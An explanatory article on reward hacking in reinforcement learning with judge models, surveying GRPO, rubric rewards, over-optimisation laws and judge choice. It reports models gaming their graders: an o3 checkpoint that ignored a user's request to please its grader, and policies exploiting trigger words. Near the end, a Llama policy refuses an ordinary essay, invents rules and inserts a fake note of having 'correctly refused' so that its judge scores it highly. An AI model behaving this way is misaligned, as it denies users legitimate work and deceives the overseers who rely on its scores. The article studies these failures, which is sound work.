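# Reward hacking and the limits of reinforcement learning from judge models

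## How a judge's score becomes a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, the attempt receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of language models use reinforcement learning late in training, after the model has learned from a very large body of text and from worked examples of following instructions.

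Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and a training run can produce millions of attempts, far more than people could read. Ordinary software can score a sum or a computer program, but not a medical explanation or a research report, so developers increasingly use another language model to score those. This second model is called the judge (papers also call it a verifier, a grader or a generative reward model). The model being trained is the policy, and each of its attempts at a task is a rollout. Judges make mistakes, and training pushes the policy towards whatever the judge scores highly, including work it scores highly by mistake. The policy's reward can therefore rise while its work gets no better, which is called reward hacking.

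### One training step

Suppose a patient who takes tablets for high blood pressure asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The policy generates four answers, called rollouts. A language model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) by a weighted random draw, so the answers differ. One warns her about the interaction between the drugs, while another gives only the standard dose. The judge then scores the four answers 8, 6, 6 and 4 out of ten.

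Is a 6 good? That depends on how hard the prompt is and how generous the judge is. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), settles the matter with an extra network, about as large as the policy, that learns to predict what score to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese company DeepSeek, got rid of the extra network. Its method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, simply compares the rollouts for one prompt with one another. With $G$ rollouts and scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is its score minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

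$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

In the example the mean is 6 and the standard deviation 1.41, so the four advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.

Next comes the update. GRPO gives every token in a rollout that rollout's advantage, then changes the policy's weights so as to raise the probability of the tokens in the best answer and lower the probability of those in the worst. The two middling answers exert no push. Note how coarse this is: if the best answer contains one sentence of bad advice, that sentence gets the same upward push as the rest. Formally, each token $t$ of rollout $i$ contributes the quantity

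$$\min\big[\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

and the update maximises its average, taken first over the tokens of each rollout and then over the rollouts in the group. Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of the token under the updated policy divided by the probability under the policy that wrote it. The clipping removes any gain from moving that ratio more than $\varepsilon$ in the favoured direction, which keeps a single batch from changing the policy too much. The last term is the KL penalty, a charge on the policy for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model it started as. It is a standard protection against pushing a fallible reward too hard, and $\beta$ sets its price.

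The loop then repeats with new prompts and a slightly different policy. In practice, groups have more than four responses. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 per question for about 144,000 questions, with a $\beta$ of 0.04. Its seven-billion-parameter model went from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) sampled 16 responses per prompt from a model of similar size and used gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to score them.

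If a judge gives every rollout in a group the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. This is one reason developers look for prompts that the policy gets right some of the time. The standard deviation is also zero in this case, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) does. With a pass-or-fail reward, dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes a large weight. One success among sixteen rollouts gets an advantage of 3.87, and each failure gets −0.26.

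The division also erases the scale of the scores. If the judge had given 6.1, 6, 6 and 5.9, the advantages would have been the same as for 8, 6, 6 and 4. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias towards prompts on which the rollouts barely differ. Some later work drops the division for that reason, but this gives less weight to prompts on which only a few rollouts succeed, and those may be the most useful to learn from. The choice is mostly technical when the score comes from a mechanical check, but a judge adds another concern. A difference of a tenth of a point may be noise, and GRPO with the division will reinforce it as strongly as a real difference in quality.

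The reward described so far depends only on the final result, which is called outcome supervision. Process supervision rewards the steps the policy took to reach the result, typically using scores from a process reward model, which grades each step.

### Where the score comes from

GRPO accepts any number as a score, whether or not it is accurate, so the results of training depend on how reliable the source of the scores is.

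The simplest source of reward is a mechanical check. For a maths problem, a program compares the final answer with the known one and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, which is the reward *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses in the GRPO formula. For code, the program runs a set of tests. Researchers call this a verifiable reward. An answer's eloquence doesn't affect it, but the reward is narrow. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that such checks reward only the final answer, not how the policy reached it, so a lucky guess with an invented derivation gets the same reward as a proof. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists style, consistency and length as other things a developer may want to reward. Much work also has nothing to check against. The Chinese company Moonshot,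 on its page for the Kimi K2 model, classes maths and competition coding as verifiable and writing a research report as non-verifiable. The patient's question about ibuprofen is also non-verifiable.

Before prompted judges came into use, developers covered such cases with a reward model that learned from human preferences. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A network then learns to give each single answer a number $r$, such that the numbers predict the choices:

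$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Once the network has been trained using this formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, it can score new rollouts without a human. It is a judge in the sense used above, but it produces only a number, without reasons. Gunjal and colleagues say that such models tend to rely on superficial features, such as response length, formatting quirks and the biases of the particular people who did the labelling, and that they need large numbers of comparisons to train.

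A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to evaluate answers, so it needs no preference data of its own. In the simplest version, which Gunjal and colleagues used as a baseline, the judge sees the prompt and one answer and gives a grade from 1 to 10, which the training code rescales to between 0 and 1. The judge can instead choose between two answers. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) showed a language model a conversation, two possible replies labelled "A" and "B", and a written principle, such as preferring the less harmful reply, then recorded the probabilities it gave to each label. Choosing is often easier than grading, but GRPO needs a number for each rollout, so the choices must be converted into scores. Bai and colleagues did this by training a reward model on the AI's choices. Alternatively, the judge can compare the rollouts in a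 group, and the resulting ranking can be converted into scores.

Grading is hard for a prompted judge largely because it has to work out the right answer itself. For example, it needs medical knowledge to check a policy's answer about ibuprofen and blood pressure. A reference answer written by an expert or a stronger model removes part of this difficulty, because the judge can compare the rollout with a trusted text.

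A rubric goes further by giving the judge a weighted list of criteria written for one prompt. For the ibuprofen question, the criteria might be that the answer mentions that the drug can raise blood pressure, suggests an alternative, and tells her to speak to a pharmacist or doctor. The judge checks each criterion, and the reward is roughly the weighted share that the answer meets. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write rubrics of 7 to 20 items with access to a reference answer. They also tried a version in which the judge reads the whole list and gives one overall grade.

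In one experiment, Gunjal and colleagues compared sources of reward by training on health questions and testing on HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations. Training on a bare grade gave 23.9%, a grade against a reference answer 31.7%, and an overall grade guided by a rubric 35.9%. I would not conclude from the last gap that rubrics are better in general, because HealthBench scores by rubric, and in the paper's main comparisons gpt-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing. The gap between a bare grade and a grade against a reference is harder to explain this way.

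### From human labels to rubrics

Until 2022, reward models were normally trained on tens of thousands of human preference labels. *Constitutional AI*, from the AI company Anthropic, replaced some of these with labels from a language model. Bai and colleagues kept 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, but for harmlessness they used 182,831 comparisons that a language model made by following 16 written principles. They wanted supervision that could keep up with more capable models and goals they could change without collecting new labels. They also argued that outsiders can learn more about the aims of training from a short list of principles than from a mass of labels that nobody can summarise. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained on the earlier human harmfulness labels.

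Verifiable rewards then proved very effective in maths and coding, but most useful work has no mechanical check. Rubric rewards, which spread in 2025, were an attempt to bring similar precision to such work. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes them as useful even where a check exists, because they can also mark down bad reasoning that ends in a correct answer. Cost is not a major obstacle. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small run of 50 training steps in which the judge cost about $12 in total, or about a tenth of a cent per rollout at 32 prompts per step and 8 rollouts per prompt. The greater problem is a strong dependence on the quality of the judge, which *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* points out.

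### What counts as reward hacking

All of these scores are proxies for what the developer actually wants. Wang and colleagues write $r^*$ for that true objective and $\tilde{r}$ for the proxy, the reward that training uses. Reward hacking is raising $\tilde{r}$ without doing what $\tilde{r}$ was meant to measure. Wang and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires $r^*$ to get worse, and they cite a formal version by Joar Skalse and colleagues in which optimising the proxy strictly lowers the expected true reward. The two definitions differ when $r^*$ stays flat. For example, a policy that gains points by learning to pad its answers may leave the patient no worse informed than before. The broader definition counts this as reward hacking, and that seems right, since the reward no longer tracks what it was meant to measure, even if nobody has been harmed yet.

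*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that even with a rubric, the policy learns to pass the rubric as the training judge applies it, which may differ from what the rubric's writer intended. Because nobody observes $r^*$ directly, researchers need a second measurement, kept out of the reward, to show that reward hacking has happened. This can be a benchmark or a reference judge, which is a stronger judge, or a panel of them, used only to check the results. A reference judge can also be wrong, so a gap between its score and the training judge's is strong evidence of reward hacking but not proof.

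*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a small, clear case of reward hacking in a model trained to critique other models' answers. The reward measured how much of a human's critique the model's own critiques recovered. The model learned to write too many critiques, since the more objections it raised, the more of the human's it was bound to match. Its training reward rose while its benchmark results fell. In a later setup with a different reward and longer training, it kept repeating identical critiques. Bai and colleagues had seen a milder form in 2022, when some of their over-trained models began adding reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to provocative prompts.

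An ordinary mistake is not reward hacking. If the policy multiplies 17 by 24 and gets 398 instead of 408, the check returns 0. The reward falls along with the quality, so training is working as it should. The case is a little less clear if a judge misses the error and gives full marks, but a single such rollout is still only a mistake by the policy and another by the judge. It becomes reward hacking if errors of that kind grow more common during training because they earn high rewards.

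Reward-seeking concerns how a model chooses its behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward hacking doesn't require this. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent learned to circle endlessly and crash into targets for points without ever finishing the race, and nothing suggests it had any notion of a grader. The paper gives a contrasting example from a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 model. The user asked for an odd number, but metadata showed a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model explicitly set the user's request aside to satisfy the grader. Reward-seeking can also occur without hacking. When the grader rewards exactly what the user wants, a reward-seeking model and a well-meaning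 one give the same answer, so Højmark and colleagues had to alter what models believed about their graders to measure reward-seeking.

Because of random error, a judge may give the same answer a 6 on one reading and a 7 on the next. This wastes some training, especially in groups where the scores are nearly tied, but the policy can't control which reading it gets, and the effects of these errors tend to cancel over many rollouts. But suppose the judge reliably adds a point whenever an answer ends with a bulleted summary. The policy can add a summary to any answer, and if nothing else separates the rollouts, every group that includes answers with and without summaries pushes the policy toward writing them.

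## Why training finds the judge's mistakes

A judge that overrates bulleted summaries can still agree with experts on nearly every answer they both score. Agreement is an average over a fixed set of answers, but training keeps changing the answers the judge scores.

### False rewards from an accurate judge

Suppose a policy answers hard medical questions, and only 10% of its answers are good. The judge passes every good answer and 5% of the bad ones. Out of 100 answers, it correctly rewards 10 and mistakenly rewards 4.5, so 31% of the rewards (4.5 of 14.5) are false, even though the judge agrees with the experts on 95.5% of the answers.

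The share of rewards given by mistake depends heavily on how hard the prompts are. The same judge gives fewer than 5% of its rewards by mistake when half the policy's answers are good, but 83% when only 1% are good. Rewards are therefore least trustworthy on the hardest prompts, where a developer often most wants the policy to improve.

A false share of 31% doesn't necessarily ruin training. A good answer is still twenty times as likely to pass as a bad one, so training on average pushes the policy towards good answers, and the false share shrinks as they become more common. Training can go wrong if the 4.5 bad answers that pass have a feature in common that the policy can reproduce.

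### How a rare trick spreads

If a prompt is so hard that all eight rollouts fail and score 0, the policy learns nothing from it. But if one of them happens to open with a phrase that leads the judge to score it 1 by mistake, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.331, so GRPO gives that rollout an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38. Training then makes the phrase more likely and the other seven attempts less likely, even if one of them was nearly right.

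On an easier prompt, where four of the other seven rollouts pass honestly, the same trick's advantage is only +0.77, and each honest success gets the same advantage. Training therefore reinforces the trick most on prompts where the policy has no honest way to score.

As a trick becomes more common, training also has more chances to reinforce it. A trick that appears in 1% of rollouts turns up in about 8% of groups of eight, but one that appears in 10% turns up in 57% of them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, notes that GRPO amplifies whatever the judge accepts, including false positives. Once every rollout uses the trick, they all get a perfect reward, so the scores are equal again and learning stops.

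### Errors that average out and errors that repeat

The simplest errors to analyse are random ones, which strike good or bad answers at fixed rates regardless of what the answers contain. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modelled GRPO with a pass-or-fail judge of this kind. Their key quantity is the share of good answers that pass minus the share of bad answers that pass:

$$J = P(\text{pass} \mid \text{good}) - P(\text{pass} \mid \text{bad})$$

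On average, a good answer's advantage exceeds a bad one's by $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $J$ is positive, good answers become more common. If it is zero, the policy drifts, and if it is negative, bad answers come to dominate. In the medical example $J$ is 0.95, so purely random errors would slow learning slightly but, in this mathematical model, would not change the final result. In experiments on Python tasks with deliberately added noise, the direction of learning changed at $J = 0$, as predicted.

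Actual training runs are finite and messier, but they often tolerate a lot of random error. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a policy trained on coding tasks with 15% noise solved 81.6% of validation problems at the first attempt, compared with 81.4% without noise. At 40% noise it solved 75.6%. The tolerance varies between models, though. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards on 30% of questions were reversed, even though $J$ was still 0.4.

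Errors that depend on a feature of the answer, like the extra point for a bulleted summary, can be much worse. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on long decimal sums, where a program can compute the right answer, and deliberately introduced errors into the check. Random errors delayed learning but barely changed the final result. When the check also accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to open with that word and stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the model began to write imitation Python code with invented output, and its accuracy collapsed. Gupta and Joshi report accuracies of 85.6% with a sound check, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

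Why was one word so much worse than the other? Egashira and colleagues explain it with what they call conditional advantage. For a trigger $t$, they took the set $S_t$ of rollouts containing it and averaged the advantages $A^*_i$ that a correct check would have given them:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A^*_i$$

Rewarding "Certainly" does limited harm because it tends to accompany sound reasoning. Imitation code tends to accompany wrong answers, so rewarding it teaches the model to reason badly. Triggers with a negative $C(t)$ led to collapse if they were common at the start, but tended to die out if they were rare. This qualifies the eight-rollout example, because although training strongly reinforces a rare trick when it appears, honest successes may displace the trick before it appears often enough to spread.

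Choosing the judge with the lower error rate can lead to a worse policy. Egashira and colleagues first used a check that accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the true value, on either side. They then halved this range so that the check accepted errors on one side only. The second check made strictly fewer mistakes at the start of training but produced a worse policy, probably because it pushed the model consistently towards overestimates or underestimates.

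Wrongly rejecting good answers did less damage in these experiments. In an extreme case, the check rejected every answer written in English. One model, Qwen, learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic anyway.

These errors were artificial, and natural ones are not always exploitable. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined mistakes already present in a deployed test suite for short Python exercises. According to Gupta and Joshi, the mistakes raised the training reward by about 8 points but left accuracy on held-out problems almost unchanged, and they did not grow over 800 steps. A weak test lets through particular wrong programs for one exercise, which don't help on the next, whereas a phrase that fools a judge on every prompt can be reused.

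A judge's score on a validation set doesn't separate these cases. It also measures the judge on answers from before training, and the policy's answers change as it trains. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge working without reference answers that correctly rejected 68% of bad answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. That measurement was made outside reinforcement learning, so it makes the problem plausible during training but doesn't show how large it is there.

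### Can a reward be safe to maximise?

One might hope to write a reward that is simpler than the true objective but never conflicts with it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when this is possible. Write $V_1(\pi)$ and $V_2(\pi)$ for the average total reward that a policy $\pi$ earns under two reward functions, $R_1$ and $R_2$. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

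$$V_1(\pi) < V_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad V_2(\pi) > V_2(\pi').$$

A pair of reward functions is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise one reward while lowering the other. Otherwise, the pair is unhackable.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at one point each. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner values it less. The reward is therefore hackable with respect to the owner's values. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable, because no plan scores higher than another on the reward but lower on the owner's values.

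But that holds only if the robot follows a fixed plan. Suppose it can also act at random, as a language model does when it draws its next token. One policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. This is worth 1.5 to the owner but earns a reward of only 0.5. Another policy cleans only the attic, 90% of the time. This is worth 0.9 to the owner and earns 0.9, so the worse policy earns more reward.

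Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so each reward function points in a direction in the space of those frequencies. If two reward functions point in even slightly different directions, and the policy can move a little in any direction, some small change to the policy raises one reward and lowers the other.

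Restricting the policies offers limited help. The theorem still holds for policies close to the best achievable reward, and for policies that act almost without randomness, because policies in both sets can still vary in every direction. With a finite list of policies, any true reward has some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the condition, missing from the original statement, that the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on a single line. The guarantee is of little use to a developer because the proof finds the safe proxy by altering the true reward, which the developer doesn't have.

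The theorem should not cause too much alarm, because it counts a tiny disagreement as much as a disastrous one, and it counts disagreements over policies that training would never reach. Strictly speaking, it doesn't cover language models, whose weights cannot produce every possible policy. Skalse and colleagues found that the result holds for some smaller infinite sets of policies and fails for others. They also stress that a hackable reward may never be hacked in practice. But the theorem does show that a judge isn't safe simply because it is nearly correct. The practical questions are how much quality is lost and how soon.

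### The over-optimisation curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this with models from the GPT-3 family. Human labels were too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of answers instead. Gao and colleagues used most of these labels to train smaller reward models, the proxies. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's score from the gold model.

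They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the best, without any training of the policy. The other way was reinforcement learning with PPO. To measure how far the optimised policy had moved from the original, they used $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the two. The gold score, set to zero at the start, followed two simple curves:

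$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, $a$ sets the early gain and $b$ sets how quickly further optimization against the proxy reduces that gain.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $a - 2bd$, so the peak is at $d = a/(2b)$, and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning the slope is $a - b\ln d - b$, so the peak is at

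$$d^* = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^*) = b\,d^*.$$

For reinforcement learning with the invented values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the gold score rises by 1.00 in the first nat of KL divergence (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). It peaks at 1.36 when $d^* = e \approx 2.72$, which is 7.4 nats. By 20 nats it has fallen to 1.12, and at 55 nats the policy is no better than when it started. The proxy's own score typically keeps rising, so the training log doesn't show this decline.

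Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for instance, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra text has stopped helping. Wang and colleagues give the same explanation for why a proxy can track quality early in training and then fail. Ordinary noise can't explain the fall. If the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance, selecting answers by the proxy would favor high noise as well as high quality. Only half of the apparent gain would be real, but the gold score would still rise.

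The curves are old, but their basic shape has held up in several settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. It used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score.

Gao and colleagues saw that more preference data helps but could not find a clean rule. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a theory in which the best attainable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. The formula fitted well in tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, though for the smallest proxies plain $\log M$ fitted about equally well.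 The tests used best-of-n and an idealised reweighting of sampled answers, not actual policy training.

Newer work with pass-or-fail checks does not fit a smooth curve as easily. Egashira and colleagues' training runs could stall or collapse depending on a single word. Gao and colleagues had warned that their laws might break down once models were capable enough to manipulate the proxy. For a prompted judge, the curves are best read as a warning that quality can fall while the reward rises, rather than as a way to calculate when it will.

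### Are early stopping and a KL penalty enough?

The curves also suggest a simple remedy, which is to stop training before the peak. They suggest that a developer who knows only roughly where the peak is would lose very little. Dividing the reinforcement-learning curve by its peak value gives $x(1 - \ln x)$, where $x = d/d^*$, whatever the values of $a$ and $b$. Stopping at half the ideal KL divergence therefore keeps 95% of the best gain, and stopping at twice the ideal keeps 92%.

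Getting that rough idea is harder because the training reward doesn't reveal the peak. The estimate has to come from a reference judge or a benchmark. The theory of Aouad and colleagues suggests letting the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the amount of preference data, so going from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles the budget. This rule can't be applied to a prompted judge, which has no such training set.

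A KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from the original policy, may not solve this problem. Gao and colleagues found that it acted much like early stopping. At a given distance from the original policy, the penalty raised the proxy's score but not the gold score, though they cautioned that this could depend on the training settings. In a 2026 experiment covered in the next section, a KL penalty did not prevent hacking.

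A more basic weakness is that the penalty applies to any change, good or bad. The policy that maximises reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose answers containing a trick make up 1% of the original model's output and get a reward of 1, while all other answers get 0. With a $\beta$ of 0.04, the value used in *DeepSeekMath*, almost every answer would contain the trick. Holding it to 10% of answers requires a $\beta$ of about 0.42, but that would also hold back a useful new skill that started at 1%. (GRPO applies the penalty token by token and rescales the rewards, so these numbers are only a guide.) The penalty is useful when the answers the judge wrongly rewards are less likely under the original model than the improved answers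 are. That is plausible for gibberish that happens to score well, but not for a stock opening phrase.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found a more extreme failure. They treated the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. If the error is independent of quality and very large errors are rare enough (a "light-tailed" error), loosening the KL penalty keeps raising true quality, provided quality has no upper limit. If very large errors are more common ("heavy-tailed"), a policy can earn an enormous reward with almost no KL divergence and no gain in quality. Suppose one answer in 100,000 gets an accidental bonus of 1,000 points. Raising its frequency to one in 1,000 adds about a point to the average reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.004 nats.

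Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents this failure, so it is probably not the main worry with a prompted judge that grades from 1 to 10. The reward models they tested also looked light-tailed. However, their reassuring result assumes that errors are independent of quality, which they say seems false in practice. A bounded reward also doesn't stop a trick that reliably earns full marks.

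The penalty has a drawback even when the judge's errors are random. In the model of Rad and colleagues, training eventually overcomes such errors if there is no penalty, but the penalty makes the policy settle at a compromise that depends on $J$, so a noisier judge makes the policy permanently worse.

Both remedies are still worth using, because they are easy to apply and limit the damage. But early stopping works only if the policy learns the task before it learns the hack, which isn't guaranteed. When Egashira and colleagues had their check accept approximate sums, the check was passing nearly every wrong answer by about step 50 of 500. Stopping before then would have avoided the hack, but the policy would also have missed most of the arithmetic that training with a sound check taught after that point.

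## Choosing a judge

Early stopping and a KL penalty limit how far a policy can exploit its judge's flaws, but the number and severity of those flaws depend on the judge. A developer chooses the judge's size, whether it writes out reasoning before scoring, whether it grades one answer at a time or compares two, and whether it is given a reference answer. These choices also determine how much compute judging takes, because the judge has to process every rollout.

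### What each option costs

A judge that only gives a score generates a token or two per rollout, while one that reasons first may generate a thousand. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. A full run with a reasoning judge used 32 GPUs for about 120 hours to train the policy, and another 32 to run the judge.

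A smaller judge saves money and may train nearly as good a policy, at least when it has a rubric. *QUBRIC* (2026) found that a judge with 32 billion parameters trained about as good a policy as one with 235 billion. Gunjal and colleagues tried four judges, and the policies trained with rubrics scored between 25.0% and 27.9%. The smallest judge, with seven billion parameters, trained the second-best of these policies, but without a rubric it trained the worst of the four, at 22.0%.

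Comparing every pair of answers takes more calls to the judge than grading each answer once. With eight rollouts per prompt, grading takes eight calls and comparing takes 28. With 16 rollouts, comparing takes 120. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, training with a judge that compared pairs took about six times as long as training with one that graded single answers.

Some methods avoid comparing every pair. *IRPM* (2026) mentions one that compares each rollout only with a single sampled rollout, so the number of calls grows in proportion to the number of rollouts. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used knockout tournaments to train a small policy to write research reports. The judge compares eight reports in four pairs, then the four winners in two pairs, then the two finalists, which takes seven calls. A report earns a point for each win. The tournament can run several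 times with new pairings, and each report's total points, rescaled to between 0 and 1, become its reward.

| How the judge scored eight reports | Judge calls per prompt | Training time, first pass through the data | Benchmark score, first pass | Benchmark score, second pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time (mean of five variants) | 8 | 11.5 hours | 39.0 | 39.8 |
| Every pair | 28 | 88.6 hours | 46.3 | 50.6 |
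| One tournament | 7 | 59.7 hours | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| Three tournaments | 21 | 67.8 hours | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| Four tournaments | 28 | 73.1 hours | 46.3 | 55.0 |

The call counts and running times in this table are more trustworthy than the scores. Qwen2.5-72B both gave the rewards and marked the benchmark, and each score comes from a single training run. Three tournaments scored higher than four after the first pass but seven points lower after the second, so much of the variation may be chance. The average for single grades also hides one variant that reached 50.7 after the second pass, level with comparing every pair. One tournament needed fewer calls than grading but took five times as long. Each extra tournament added only three to five hours, so the number of calls explains little of that difference.

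Giving the judge a reference answer is a much cheaper way to improve it. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 11 open models to pick the better of two answers. With a standard prompt, the models agreed with human choices 72.3% of the time on average. With a reference answer from GPT-4o, a stronger model, and detailed instructions on how to use it, they agreed 79.1% of the time. Both parts mattered, because the reference with little guidance gave only 74.0%, and a careful prompt without a reference gave 73.7%. Weak judges gained the most, with Llama-3-8B rising from 60.1% to 77.5% while Llama-3.1-70B stayed close to 85.2%.

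For a training experiment, Shi and colleagues bought 60,000 reference answers from the model DeepSeek-V3 for about $40. They had two small models judge their own answers, then trained each model on the answers it had ranked best and worst. Llama-3-8B won 73.1% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval benchmark after training on judgments made with the references, and 67.5% after training on judgments made without them. But another language model also decided those comparisons. The instructions for judging with references also discouraged content that went beyond the reference, which could penalise a good answer that takes a different approach.

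Gunjal and colleagues found that reference answers also help the model that writes the rubrics. When it wrote rubrics without them, the trained policy's HealthBench score fell from 35.9% to 32.0%.

### An experiment with a gold-standard judge

Researchers usually compare judges by their agreement with trusted labels on a fixed set of answers. Liu and colleagues tested whether this agreement predicts what happens in training. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a stronger model in place of human judgement. This gold standard, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9 on a wide range of prompts. Liu and colleagues then trained smaller judges, built from Qwen3 models, on about 164,000 of these scores.

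The non-reasoning judges had between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and learned to output a score directly. The reasoning judges had at most 8 billion, because they cost more to train and run. They first learned to imitate the gold standard's written reasoning as well as its scores, a technique called distillation. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for getting close to the gold score. If the gold score was $s$ and the judge gave $\hat{s}$, the judge earned

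$$1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81},$$

or −1 if its output contained no valid score. An error of three points therefore still earned 0.89. This second stage mostly taught the judges to finish cleanly, cutting malformed outputs from 5–10% to under 1%.

Each judge then provided the reward for training small policies, which started from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Liu and colleagues trained them with GRPO, using eight rollouts per prompt, for up to 1,200 steps. To avoid ties, they set the reward to the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. A judge that puts 60% on an 8 and 40% on a 9 gives a reward of 8.4.

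The gold standard acted as a reference judge, scoring the policies on 1,000 separate prompts. It wasn't fully independent, because the training judges had learned from it.

Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge eventually hacked it. Most reached the maximum reward of 9, while their gold scores rose at first and then fell, as in the over-optimisation curves. Larger judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it.

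Liu and colleagues tried two remedies with that largest judge. They first trained the Llama policy with a KL penalty, using weights from 0.001 to 0.1, but the policy hacked the judge at every weight. They also gave the judge a rubric for each prompt, written by the gold standard, both during the judge's own training and while it supplied rewards. The judge then agreed with the gold standard slightly more often, but the policies still hacked it.

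### How the reasoning judges failed

Training with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges looked like a success because the gold scores kept rising along with the reward. The gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply.

Liu and colleagues then read the Llama policy's outputs. One prompt asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The policy refused, saying that "platform policy" did not allow it to write essays. It printed a line marking the end of its response, followed by a note that the response had "correctly refused the task". It then made up rules that banned 350-word texts and questions about habits, and said several times that the request broke them. The gold standard accepted the invented rules as real in its written reasoning and gave a score of 9. The policy used this strategy consistently in the 100 outputs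 that Liu and colleagues inspected.

The judge's instructions already marked where the answer began and ended, and told the judge to give a very low score to any answer that seemed designed to manipulate it. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times, adding rules aimed at this trick, but the trick still worked on the gold-standard judge.

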